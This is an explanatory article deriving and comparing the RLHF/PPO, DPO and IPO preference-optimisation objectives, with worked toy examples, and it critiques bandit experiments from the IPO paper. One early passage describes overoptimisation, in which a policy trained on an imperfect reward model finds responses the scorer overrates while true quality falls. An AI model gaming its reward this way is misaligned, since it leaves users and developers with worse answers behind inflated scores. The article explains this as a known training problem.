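# IPO, KTO and GRPO: what each changes in the preference-optimisation objective

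## What do RLHF and DPO optimise?

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training. By then, the model has learnt to continue text and usually to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation uses judgements about which answers are better to change how likely the model is to give one answer rather than another. The first widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second network to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, has the same purpose but does not use the scoring network. Three later methods change parts of this design: Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO) and Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO).

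All of these methods treat the language model as a *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Given a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, and each method uses it to limit how far the policy drifts from it.

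### From a preference record to a reward model

A preference record consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a forum post, and a labeller picks a summary that includes the poster's question over one that leaves it out. The record contains this choice but not how much better the chosen summary was.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected such records from about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so any single record is noisy evidence, and a method that learns from it needs some account of how the noise arises.

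The usual account is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 between two responses gives a 50% chance that the first is preferred, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 points to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gap. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

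The model also assumes that labellers' overall preferences do not form a cycle. If most labellers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce those preferences, because A would need a higher reward than itself.

A *reward model* is a network that estimates $r$ from the records. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the standard construction: take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number. Training minimises

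$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the records. A pair that the model scores in the right order with a gap of 2 costs 0.13; the same gap in the wrong order costs 2.13.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted within a single pass when they shuffled all pairs into one pool, because pairs from the same ranking share responses. Keeping each prompt's pairs together prevented the overfitting. To test how well reward models generalise to new people, they split the labellers into five groups and held out one group at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another, but the models were still wrong on more than a quarter of comparisons.

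### Expected reward minus β times KL divergence

A policy trained only to raise an imperfect score will eventually find responses that the reward model overrates. The field calls the result *overoptimisation*: true quality falls while the score keeps climbing. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

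averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets the price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

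This objective has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Write the KL divergence as the expectation above, divide the objective by $-\beta$, and the problem becomes to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log q(x,y)\big], \qquad q(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

This would be a KL divergence too, except that $q$ does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing $q$ by its own sum,

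$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

repairs that and adds only a term, $-\log Z(x)$, that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions match. So the best policy is the rescaled $q$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, take each response's original probability, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale so that everything sums to 1. Here is the result for a toy prompt with only three possible responses:

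| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 5 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With $\beta = 1$, a policy identical to the reference has an average reward of 0.70 and no KL penalty. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, which leaves 0.39. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, which leaves 1.03. A response with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward, so the method can only reweight responses the starting model can already produce.

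Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens.

### How PPO pursues the objective

RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and error. A response is a sequence of discrete tokens, so the reward has no gradient with respect to the text. The standard solution is Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017.

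Each round starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes a response to each, and the reward model scores the finished response. The trainer includes the KL penalty in the reward by subtracting $\beta$ times the log-ratio at every token. The log-ratio is the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's probability. The trainer then computes an *advantage* for each token, which measures how much better the result was than a baseline, and updates the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The baseline comes from a *value function*, a learned network that predicts the reward still to come from a partial response. PPO limits the size of each update by clipping. The updated policy then writes the responses for the next round.

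RLHF with PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. Training updates only the policy and the value function. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters but used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, partly because training a larger one could be unstable. They initialised the value function as a copy of the reward model. They also added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text, because PPO alone had lowered its scores on several public language benchmarks. Labellers preferred the largest model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

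### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective and read its solution backwards. The optimum gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Substituting the expression for both responses makes the two copies cancel:

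$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The toy example shows the cancellation. At $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is $0.97$ for C and $-1.03$ for A. Each is the response's reward minus $\log Z = 1.03$, so subtracting one from the other removes $\log Z$ and leaves 2, the reward gap.

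The difference between the two log-ratios is the *margin*, $h$. It measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference policy did. The last step puts the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights), in place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the records exactly as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h)\big], \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

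Computing this takes four log-probabilities per record, two from the policy and two from the reference policy. It requires no sampling, value function or separate reward model. The paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model" because $\beta$ times the log-ratio is its implicit reward.

The gradient shows what one training step does to a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

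Each step raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, with a strength that depends on the weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy and $h = 0$. For a pair in the wrong order, with $h = -10$, it is 0.73. The weight falls to 0.27 at $h = 10$, 0.007 at $h = 50$ and about 0.00005 at $h = 100$. It never reaches zero at any finite margin, so training keeps widening the margin even for pairs the policy already orders correctly. The gradient in the paper's main text is correct, but the appendix swaps the two responses. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from his textbook's accompanying course, derives the gradient with the correct signs.

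Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weighting, which simply raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, can make the model degenerate. Even with the weighting, the loss depends only on the margin. Lambert points out that the margin can widen while both probabilities fall, provided the rejected response's falls faster, and he shows a training run of a one-billion-parameter model in which the preferred response does lose probability.

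### Do the two methods reach the same policy?

In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy whenever some finite set of rewards minimises the Bradley–Terry loss (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*). This holds even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. The condition rules out data in which the loss keeps falling as some reward goes to infinity, as happens when one response wins every comparison it enters.

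That theorem is about optima and gives little indication of where a training run will end. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO in training runs on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward so that they could measure reward and KL divergence exactly. Over 22 runs with different settings, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. Both methods had the same objective, so the gap must come from how well each one optimises it. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. These results date from 2023 and used models of at most 6 billion parameters and PPO implementations of that time, so they do not settle which method is better in general.

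### Offline and online training

The two methods also train on different text. PPO trains *online*, which means the policy generates new responses throughout training and the reward model scores them. DPO, as originally described, trains *offline* on a fixed set of responses, ideally generated by the reference policy. When they were not, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using that as the reference, to narrow the mismatch.

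Because training is offline, the loss constrains only the responses in the data. If the records for the toy prompt compare only A with C, DPO at $\beta = 1$ fixes the ratio of C's probability to A's at about 2.96. The true optimum, which gives B a probability of 0.29, has this ratio, but a policy that gives B 0.90 and splits the remainder between A and C in the same ratio has an identical DPO loss. Azar and colleagues use a similar three-response example to show that their own loss can have infinitely many minimisers when the data do not cover everything the reference policy might produce.

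An online method could catch the problem. A policy that gave B a probability of 0.90 would write B often, so the reward model would score it and the KL penalty would count against it. But the reward model has never seen a comparison that involves B either, so its score is a guess from similar text. Azar and colleagues list the assumption that a reward model remains accurate on responses unlike those it trained on as one of the two approximations on which RLHF rests. Whether online training makes up for the gap in the data therefore depends on how reliable the scorer is. A check that compares a final answer with the known solution is more reliable than a network that is wrong on a quarter of comparisons.

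Lambert also notes that DPO optimises towards a single distance from the reference policy, set by the dataset and the chosen $\beta$, while online training applies the penalty to each new sample. Some online runs also adjust the penalty's strength during training.

DPO can also use fresh data. A developer can sample new pairs from the current policy, collect judgements on them and run DPO again. Lambert describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers inside such a loop. Early RLHF also used data from earlier models, as Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet been trained with PPO.

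### The choices behind each method

Each method here chooses a form of feedback, a source of responses, the shape of its loss, and where to apply the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference policy. RLHF with PPO applies this constraint as an explicit penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as implicit, since it enters only through the reference probabilities in the loss.

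RLHF was applied to language models before InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues say their InstructGPT method follows Ziegler and colleagues (2019), who applied it to continuing text in a given style, and Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who applied it to summaries. Azar and colleagues first circulated IPO in 2023; it keeps DPO's preference pairs but replaces the loss with one that has a finite target for the margin. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO in 2024. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, describes KTO's only criterion as whether an output is desirable or undesirable for a given input.

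Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in their 2024 paper on the DeepSeekMath model. It is derived from PPO rather than DPO. GRPO keeps PPO's cycle of sampling, scoring and clipped updates but drops the value function. Instead, it samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores them relative to one another. Lambert's textbook covers GRPO with PPO as a policy-gradient algorithm and DPO in a separate chapter.

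| Method | Introduced by | Form of feedback | Source of responses | Shape of the loss | Place of the regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019; Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Pairs or rankings, which a reward model converts into scores | Online | Clipped policy-gradient loss; advantages from a value function | KL penalty inside the reward, token by token |
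| DPO | Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Pairs | Offline | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which keeps falling as the margin grows | Reference policy inside the margin; β scales the margin |
| IPO | Azar and colleagues, 2023 | Pairs | Offline | Squared distance between the margin and a finite target | Reference policy inside the margin; β sets the target |
| KTO | Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2024 | Single responses with a good-or-bad label | Offline | S-shaped function of one response's log-ratio | Reference policy inside the log-ratio, and an estimate of the KL divergence as the zero point |
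| GRPO | Shao and colleagues, 2024 | A score for each response, from a reward model or a verifiable reward | Online, in groups | Clipped policy-gradient loss; advantages from the group | Separate KL term in the loss |

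## Why can DPO overfit, and how does IPO prevent it?

DPO keeps widening the margin of a correctly ordered pair unless conflicting labels stop it. If eight out of ten labellers prefer one summary to another, the two who disagree limit the margin, and the loss reaches its minimum where the implied preference is 0.8. If all the labels agree, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Azar and colleagues argue that preference datasets contain many such pairs and that no value of β can keep the policy near the reference on them, and they propose IPO to fix this.

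### A common objective for RLHF and DPO

The argument starts from an objective that covers both methods, which Azar and colleagues call ΨPO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi). It uses preference probabilities directly instead of rewards:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $p(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$ for a given prompt. The distribution $\mu$ is the source of the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases as its input rises. The policy writes a response, $\mu$ supplies a rival, and the policy earns $\Psi$ of its chance of winning. The best policy has the same form as in RLHF, with the average of $\Psi$ over rivals in place of the reward:

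$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(p(y\succ y'))\big]\Big).$$

One choice of $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is the inverse of $\sigma$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $p(y\succ y')=\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, so $\Psi(p(y\succ y'))$ is $r(y)-r(y')$. Averaging over rival responses $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, and a constant doesn't change which policy is best. This version of ΨPO therefore has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. This may not hold if people's preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry.

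Written this way, the formula shows how much the objective rewards the policy for winning more often. Raising its chance of winning from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, the same as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91. Few people would value those two improvements equally. The log-odds also have no upper limit.

### What happens when every label agrees

Suppose everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$. The log-odds of that preference are then infinite, but a policy that always answers $y$ has a finite KL penalty of $-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Even with $\beta=10$ and a reference probability of one in a million, the penalty is only 138. The infinite reward outweighs it, so the optimal policy gives $y'$ zero probability at every $\beta$.

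Samples of labels are often unanimous, even though true unanimity may be rare. If the true probability of preferring the better response is 0.8, three independent labels all agree, one way or the other, 52% of the time, and five all favour the better response 33% of the time. A single label is always unanimous, and it favours the worse response one time in five. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that preference data often contain only one or a few judgements per pair.

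If no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response, DPO's loss provably drives the margin of every pair to infinity, whatever the value of β. The loss is lowest for any policy that gives zero probability to every rejected response and some probability, however small, to every preferred one. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

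A language model shares its weights across responses instead of having a separate parameter for each, so a step on one pair affects others, which can limit how large the margins grow. Fisch and colleagues reply that models have billions of parameters and far fewer records, so the idealised case is closer to practice than it looks. Training also stops after a finite number of steps, and β matters when a run stops early. A pair's loss falls to 0.01 at a margin of 4.6 when $\beta=1$, but only at a margin of 46 when $\beta=0.1$. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial defence. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO and IPO after a finite number of steps because they consider that closer to practice than analysing converged policies. The overfitting argument describes where minimising DPO's loss leads, but how far a particular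 run gets is an empirical question.

### Why a reward model may protect RLHF

In theory, RLHF has the same problem. Its reward model minimises the same logistic loss, which for a pair with unanimous preferences is lowest when the reward gap is infinite. Azar and colleagues think RLHF is more robust in practice because the reward model underfits, partly because developers deliberately regularise it. The reward gap then stays finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference policy.

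Suppose an underfitted reward model gives two responses a reward gap of 4, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The optimal policy then gives the preferred response a probability of 0.98 at $\beta=1$ and 0.60 at $\beta=10$, so $\beta$ still controls the outcome. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses the regularisation that this underfitting happened to provide.

This explanation is plausible, but Azar and colleagues did not train an RLHF system to test it. The protection is also not automatic, since reward models can overfit too, as InstructGPT's did at first. Fisch and colleagues apply the same idea by keeping DPO's offline training but fitting the policy's margins to the reward gaps of an explicit reward model, which a developer can regularise separately.

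### Deriving IPO's loss

IPO keeps the ΨPO objective and sets $\Psi(q)=q$, the identity function that gives the method its name. The policy maximises the untransformed probability that its response is preferred to one from $\mu$, minus the KL penalty. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as the RLHF objective with a response's average chance of being preferred as the reward. That reward lies between 0 and 1, so no pair, however one-sided, can outweigh the penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) draws the same contrast with DPO, noting that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term.

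Write $w(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}[p(y\succ y')]$ for the win rate of $y$ against responses from $\mu$. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$. Taking the ratio for two responses removes the normalising constant, as in DPO, and gives the margin between them:

$$h^*(y,y') = \frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta}.$$

Two win rates can differ by at most 1, so no optimal margin exceeds $1/\beta$.

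A developer could estimate $w$ and use it as a reward in reinforcement learning. To avoid that, Azar and colleagues look for the policy whose margins satisfy this equation, by minimising the squared error over pairs drawn from $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h(y,y')-\frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

They prove that this has exactly one minimum when $\mu$ and the reference policy cover the same responses. But the dataset contains no win rates. It contains labels $I(y,y')$, equal to 1 if the labeller preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise. IPO replaces the difference in win rates with the label:

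$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h(y,y')-\frac{I(y,y')}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

This looks like a mistake at first, because the average label for a pair is $p(y\succ y')$, which generally differs from $w(y)-w(y')$. For example, if there are two equally common responses and everyone prefers $y$, the label is 1, but the win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, a difference of only 0.5.

The replacement works because both responses come from $\mu$, so each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, and swapping the order flips the sign of $h$. When the two squares are expanded, both contain $h^2$ and a term that doesn't depend on the policy, which can't affect which policy minimises the loss. Only the cross-terms could differ. One contains the average of $h$ times the label, and the other contains the average of $h$ times the difference in win rates.

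Let $u(y)$ be the log-ratio of $y$, so that $h(y,y')=u(y)-u(y')$. For a fixed $y$, the label averages $w(y)$ over its rivals. For a fixed $y'$, it averages $1-w(y')$, because a label of 1 means that $y'$ lost. So

$$\mathbb{E}[h\,I] = \mathbb{E}[u(y)\,w(y)] - \mathbb{E}\big[u(y')\,(1-w(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[u(y)\,(2w(y)-1)\big].$$

For the other cross-term, use the fact that the average win rate over $\mu$ is exactly one half, since every comparison has one winner and one loser:

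$$\mathbb{E}\big[h\,(w(y)-w(y'))\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[u(y)\,w(y)] - 2\cdot\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[u(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[u(y)\,(2w(y)-1)\big].$$

The cross-terms match, so the two losses differ only by a constant. Individual preference labels can therefore replace the win rates, without assuming a Bradley–Terry model.

The last step applies the symmetry to the dataset itself. Each record counts twice, once in the order $(y_w,y_l)$ with label 1 and once in the order $(y_l,y_w)$ with label 0. The average of the two squared errors is

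$$\tfrac12\left[\left(h-\tfrac1\beta\right)^2+h^2\right] = \left(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\tfrac{1}{4\beta^2},$$

where $h$ is the margin of the preferred response over the rejected one. Dropping the constant gives IPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The target $1/(2\beta)$ is the midpoint between $1/\beta$, which a label of 1 asks for, and 0.

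Published versions of the IPO loss differ in scale. The preprint by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) gives the loss as above. The 2024 conference version multiplies it by β, which changes the size of the gradient but not the location of the minimum. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write the loss as $(\beta h-1)^2$. Here the target for $h$ is $1/\beta$, so β must be twice as large to match the target above.

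### What one training step does

The gradient of IPO's loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\right].$$

The DPO and IPO gradients contain the same difference of log-probability gradients and differ only in the number that multiplies it. The table gives that number at $\beta=0.1$, where IPO's target margin is 5. A positive value means the step widens the margin.

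| Margin | DPO: $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ | IPO: $1/\beta-2h$ |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.073 | 30 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.027 | −10 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | −90 |

The learning rate can compensate for the difference in scale between the columns, but not the difference in sign. As the margin grows, DPO's number shrinks towards zero but stays positive. IPO's reaches zero at the target and is negative beyond it, so if a pair's margin is too wide, a step makes the preferred response less likely relative to the rejected one. *3D-Properties* (2024) gives the gradient with respect to the preferred response's probability, which is the same factor, $2(h-\frac{1}{2\beta})$, divided by that probability.

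The negative pushes in the table provide the regularisation, but the squared loss also pushes hard on pairs with very negative margins. A pair with a margin of −10 gets three times the push of a pair at the start of training, and the push keeps growing as the margin falls. If that pair is mislabelled, IPO pushes strongly in the wrong direction, whereas DPO's push can never exceed β. As with DPO, the preferred response can also lose probability while the margin rises to its target.

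Some other losses also stop widening the margin at a finite point, as IPO does. Tang and colleagues treat preference optimisation as classifying which of two responses people prefer. DPO then corresponds to the logistic loss, IPO to the squared loss, and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) to the hinge loss $\max(0,1-\beta h)$. The hinge loss is zero for any margin above $1/\beta$, so it stops widening the margin there but does not reduce a wider one. When Tang and colleagues reran one of Azar and colleagues' small experiments with six losses, the squared, truncated squared and hinge losses kept the policy closer to the reference. The logistic loss and two others with tails that decay slowly were more likely to end in a deterministic policy.

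### A worked example with two responses

Suppose two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are equally likely under both the reference policy and $\mu$, and everyone prefers $y_1$. The win rate of $y_1$ against responses drawn from $\mu$ is 0.75, because half the draws are $y_1$ itself, which it beats half the time, and the rest are $y_2$, which it always beats. The win rate of $y_2$ is 0.25. IPO's optimal margin is $0.5/\beta$, so $y_1$ gets a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$.

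If only 80% of people prefer $y_1$, the win rates are 0.65 and 0.35 and the margin is $0.3/\beta$. The labels alone give the same margin. Four records in five have a target of $+0.5/\beta$ for the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$, the fifth has $-0.5/\beta$, and the average target, $0.3/\beta$, minimises the squared error. DPO instead matches $\beta h$ to the log-odds of 0.8, which are 1.39.

| β | Unanimous: IPO | Unanimous: DPO | 80% prefer $y_1$: IPO | 80% prefer $y_1$: DPO |
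|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | 1 | 0.507 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.999999 |

The entries are the probability that each method's optimal policy gives to $y_1$; for unanimous labels, DPO approaches 1 without reaching it.

With split labels, both methods respond to β. At $\beta=1$, DPO reproduces the true preference of 0.8, while IPO gives the better response a probability of only 0.574. The same β does not mean the same strength of regularisation in the two methods, so comparing them row by row is slightly unfair. A fairer test is how far each policy moves when a small sample happens to be unanimous although the true preference is 0.8. At $\beta=1$, the probability of the better response rises from 0.574 to 0.622 under IPO and from 0.8 to 1 under DPO. If the only label mistakenly favours the worse response, the probability of the better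 one is 0.378 under IPO and 0 under DPO.

IPO can still produce a near-deterministic policy. With unanimous labels and $\beta=0.1$, it gives the winner a probability of 0.993. But IPO restores the developer's control, because raising $\beta$ brings its policy back towards the reference, whereas DPO's optimum on unanimous labels doesn't respond this way.

### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested these predictions on bandit problems, in which the policy chooses from a fixed list of options without a prompt. They did not train a language model. In the first experiments, each policy consisted of three numbers, one per option, which a softmax converted into probabilities. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser and repeated every run with 10 random seeds.

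In the first dataset, $y_a$ beats $y_b$, $y_b$ beats $y_c$ and $y_a$ beats $y_c$, once each. DPO converged on $y_a$ at every $\beta$ tested, while IPO's policy stayed close to uniform when $\beta$ was large. By the formula for IPO's optimum, $y_a$ has probability 0.34 at $\beta=10$, 0.45 at $\beta=1$ and 0.96 at $\beta=0.1$.

Another experiment was meant to show that DPO eliminates an option with no recorded wins, $y_c$, while IPO keeps it. The paper lists the dataset as two records, $y_a$ beats $y_b$ and $y_b$ beats $y_a$, and reports that DPO ignored the reference policy while IPO lowered the probability of $y_c$ only gradually. Those records can't produce that result, because neither contains $y_c$ and so neither loss has a term that acts on it directly. The records also contradict each other, so both losses have their minimum at a margin of zero, where training starts. Apart from noise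 from the random batches, both methods should leave the policy uniform. The preprint lists the same dataset, so the error, whether in the printed records or in the experiment, predates the published version.

The claim holds without that experiment. If we add a record in which $y_b$ beats $y_c$, DPO's loss does push the probability of $y_c$ towards zero at every β, while IPO at $\beta=1$ leaves it at 0.23. The first dataset also supports the claim, because $y_c$ loses both of its comparisons there.

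A larger experiment in the appendix is closer to real data. It has 1,000 options that people like equally, so the correct policy is uniform. Azar and colleagues drew 1,000 random comparisons, so each option appeared in two on average. By chance, about 230 options lost every comparison they entered and about 230 others won every one. With weak regularisation, both methods fitted this noise, and DPO gave some losing options a probability of about $e^{-57}$. As β rose, IPO's policy became nearly uniform, but DPO's did not. In a variant with 100 options and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy as the data grew, but IPO needed only a fraction as many comparisons.

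The last case has four options and preferences that partly form a cycle. Option $y_1$ beats $y_2$ 99% of the time, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ 75% of the time and $y_3$ beats $y_1$ 75% of the time, while $y_4$ beats each of the others 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at $\beta=0.1$ IPO favours $y_4$ and DPO favours $y_1$, and they attribute DPO's choice to the lopsided 99% preference. The formula predicts IPO's choice, since $y_4$ has a win rate of 0.69 against 0.50 for $y_1$. DPO's choice is harder to explain, because when every pair is equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their total wins and so also puts $y_4$ first. The fitted reward for $y_4$ is about 0.85 higher than for $y_1$, which at $\beta=0.1$ would give $y_4$ more than 99.9% of the probability. Uneven sampling of the pairs could produce the choice reported for DPO.

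The experiments support the argument about unanimous labels, but offer little evidence that IPO picks better winners. A few softmax policies are too little evidence for Azar and colleagues' conclusion that the experiments prove IPO better suited to sampled preferences. They leave language models to future work.

### What IPO gives up

IPO's optimum depends on $\mu$ because it uses each response's win rate against responses drawn from $\mu$. Suppose C beats both A and B 55% of the time, and A beats B 99% of the time. C is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each alternative. But if the three are equally common in the data, A's win rate is 0.65 and C's is 0.53, because A beats B so often. With a uniform reference, IPO therefore makes A the most likely response. If B made up less than a tenth of the responses, C would be the most likely instead.

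Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that this is unavoidable, because for any fixed $\mu$, some set of preferences has a Condorcet winner that IPO fails to rank first. Choosing $\mu$ to suit the particular preferences can always correct the ranking, which their proof does by giving more weight to the better responses. When preferences do follow Bradley–Terry, IPO ranks responses correctly relative to the reference policy under any $\mu$. The size of the margins still depends on $\mu$, whereas DPO's optimum does not in that case. IPO thus avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption but is more sensitive than DPO to how the responses were sampled.

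One way to deal with this is to train on responses from the current policy. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) study an online version of IPO in which the current policy generates both responses and a trained preference model picks the better one. They show that the optimum is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy can do better against this policy than it does against itself, once the KL penalties are included.

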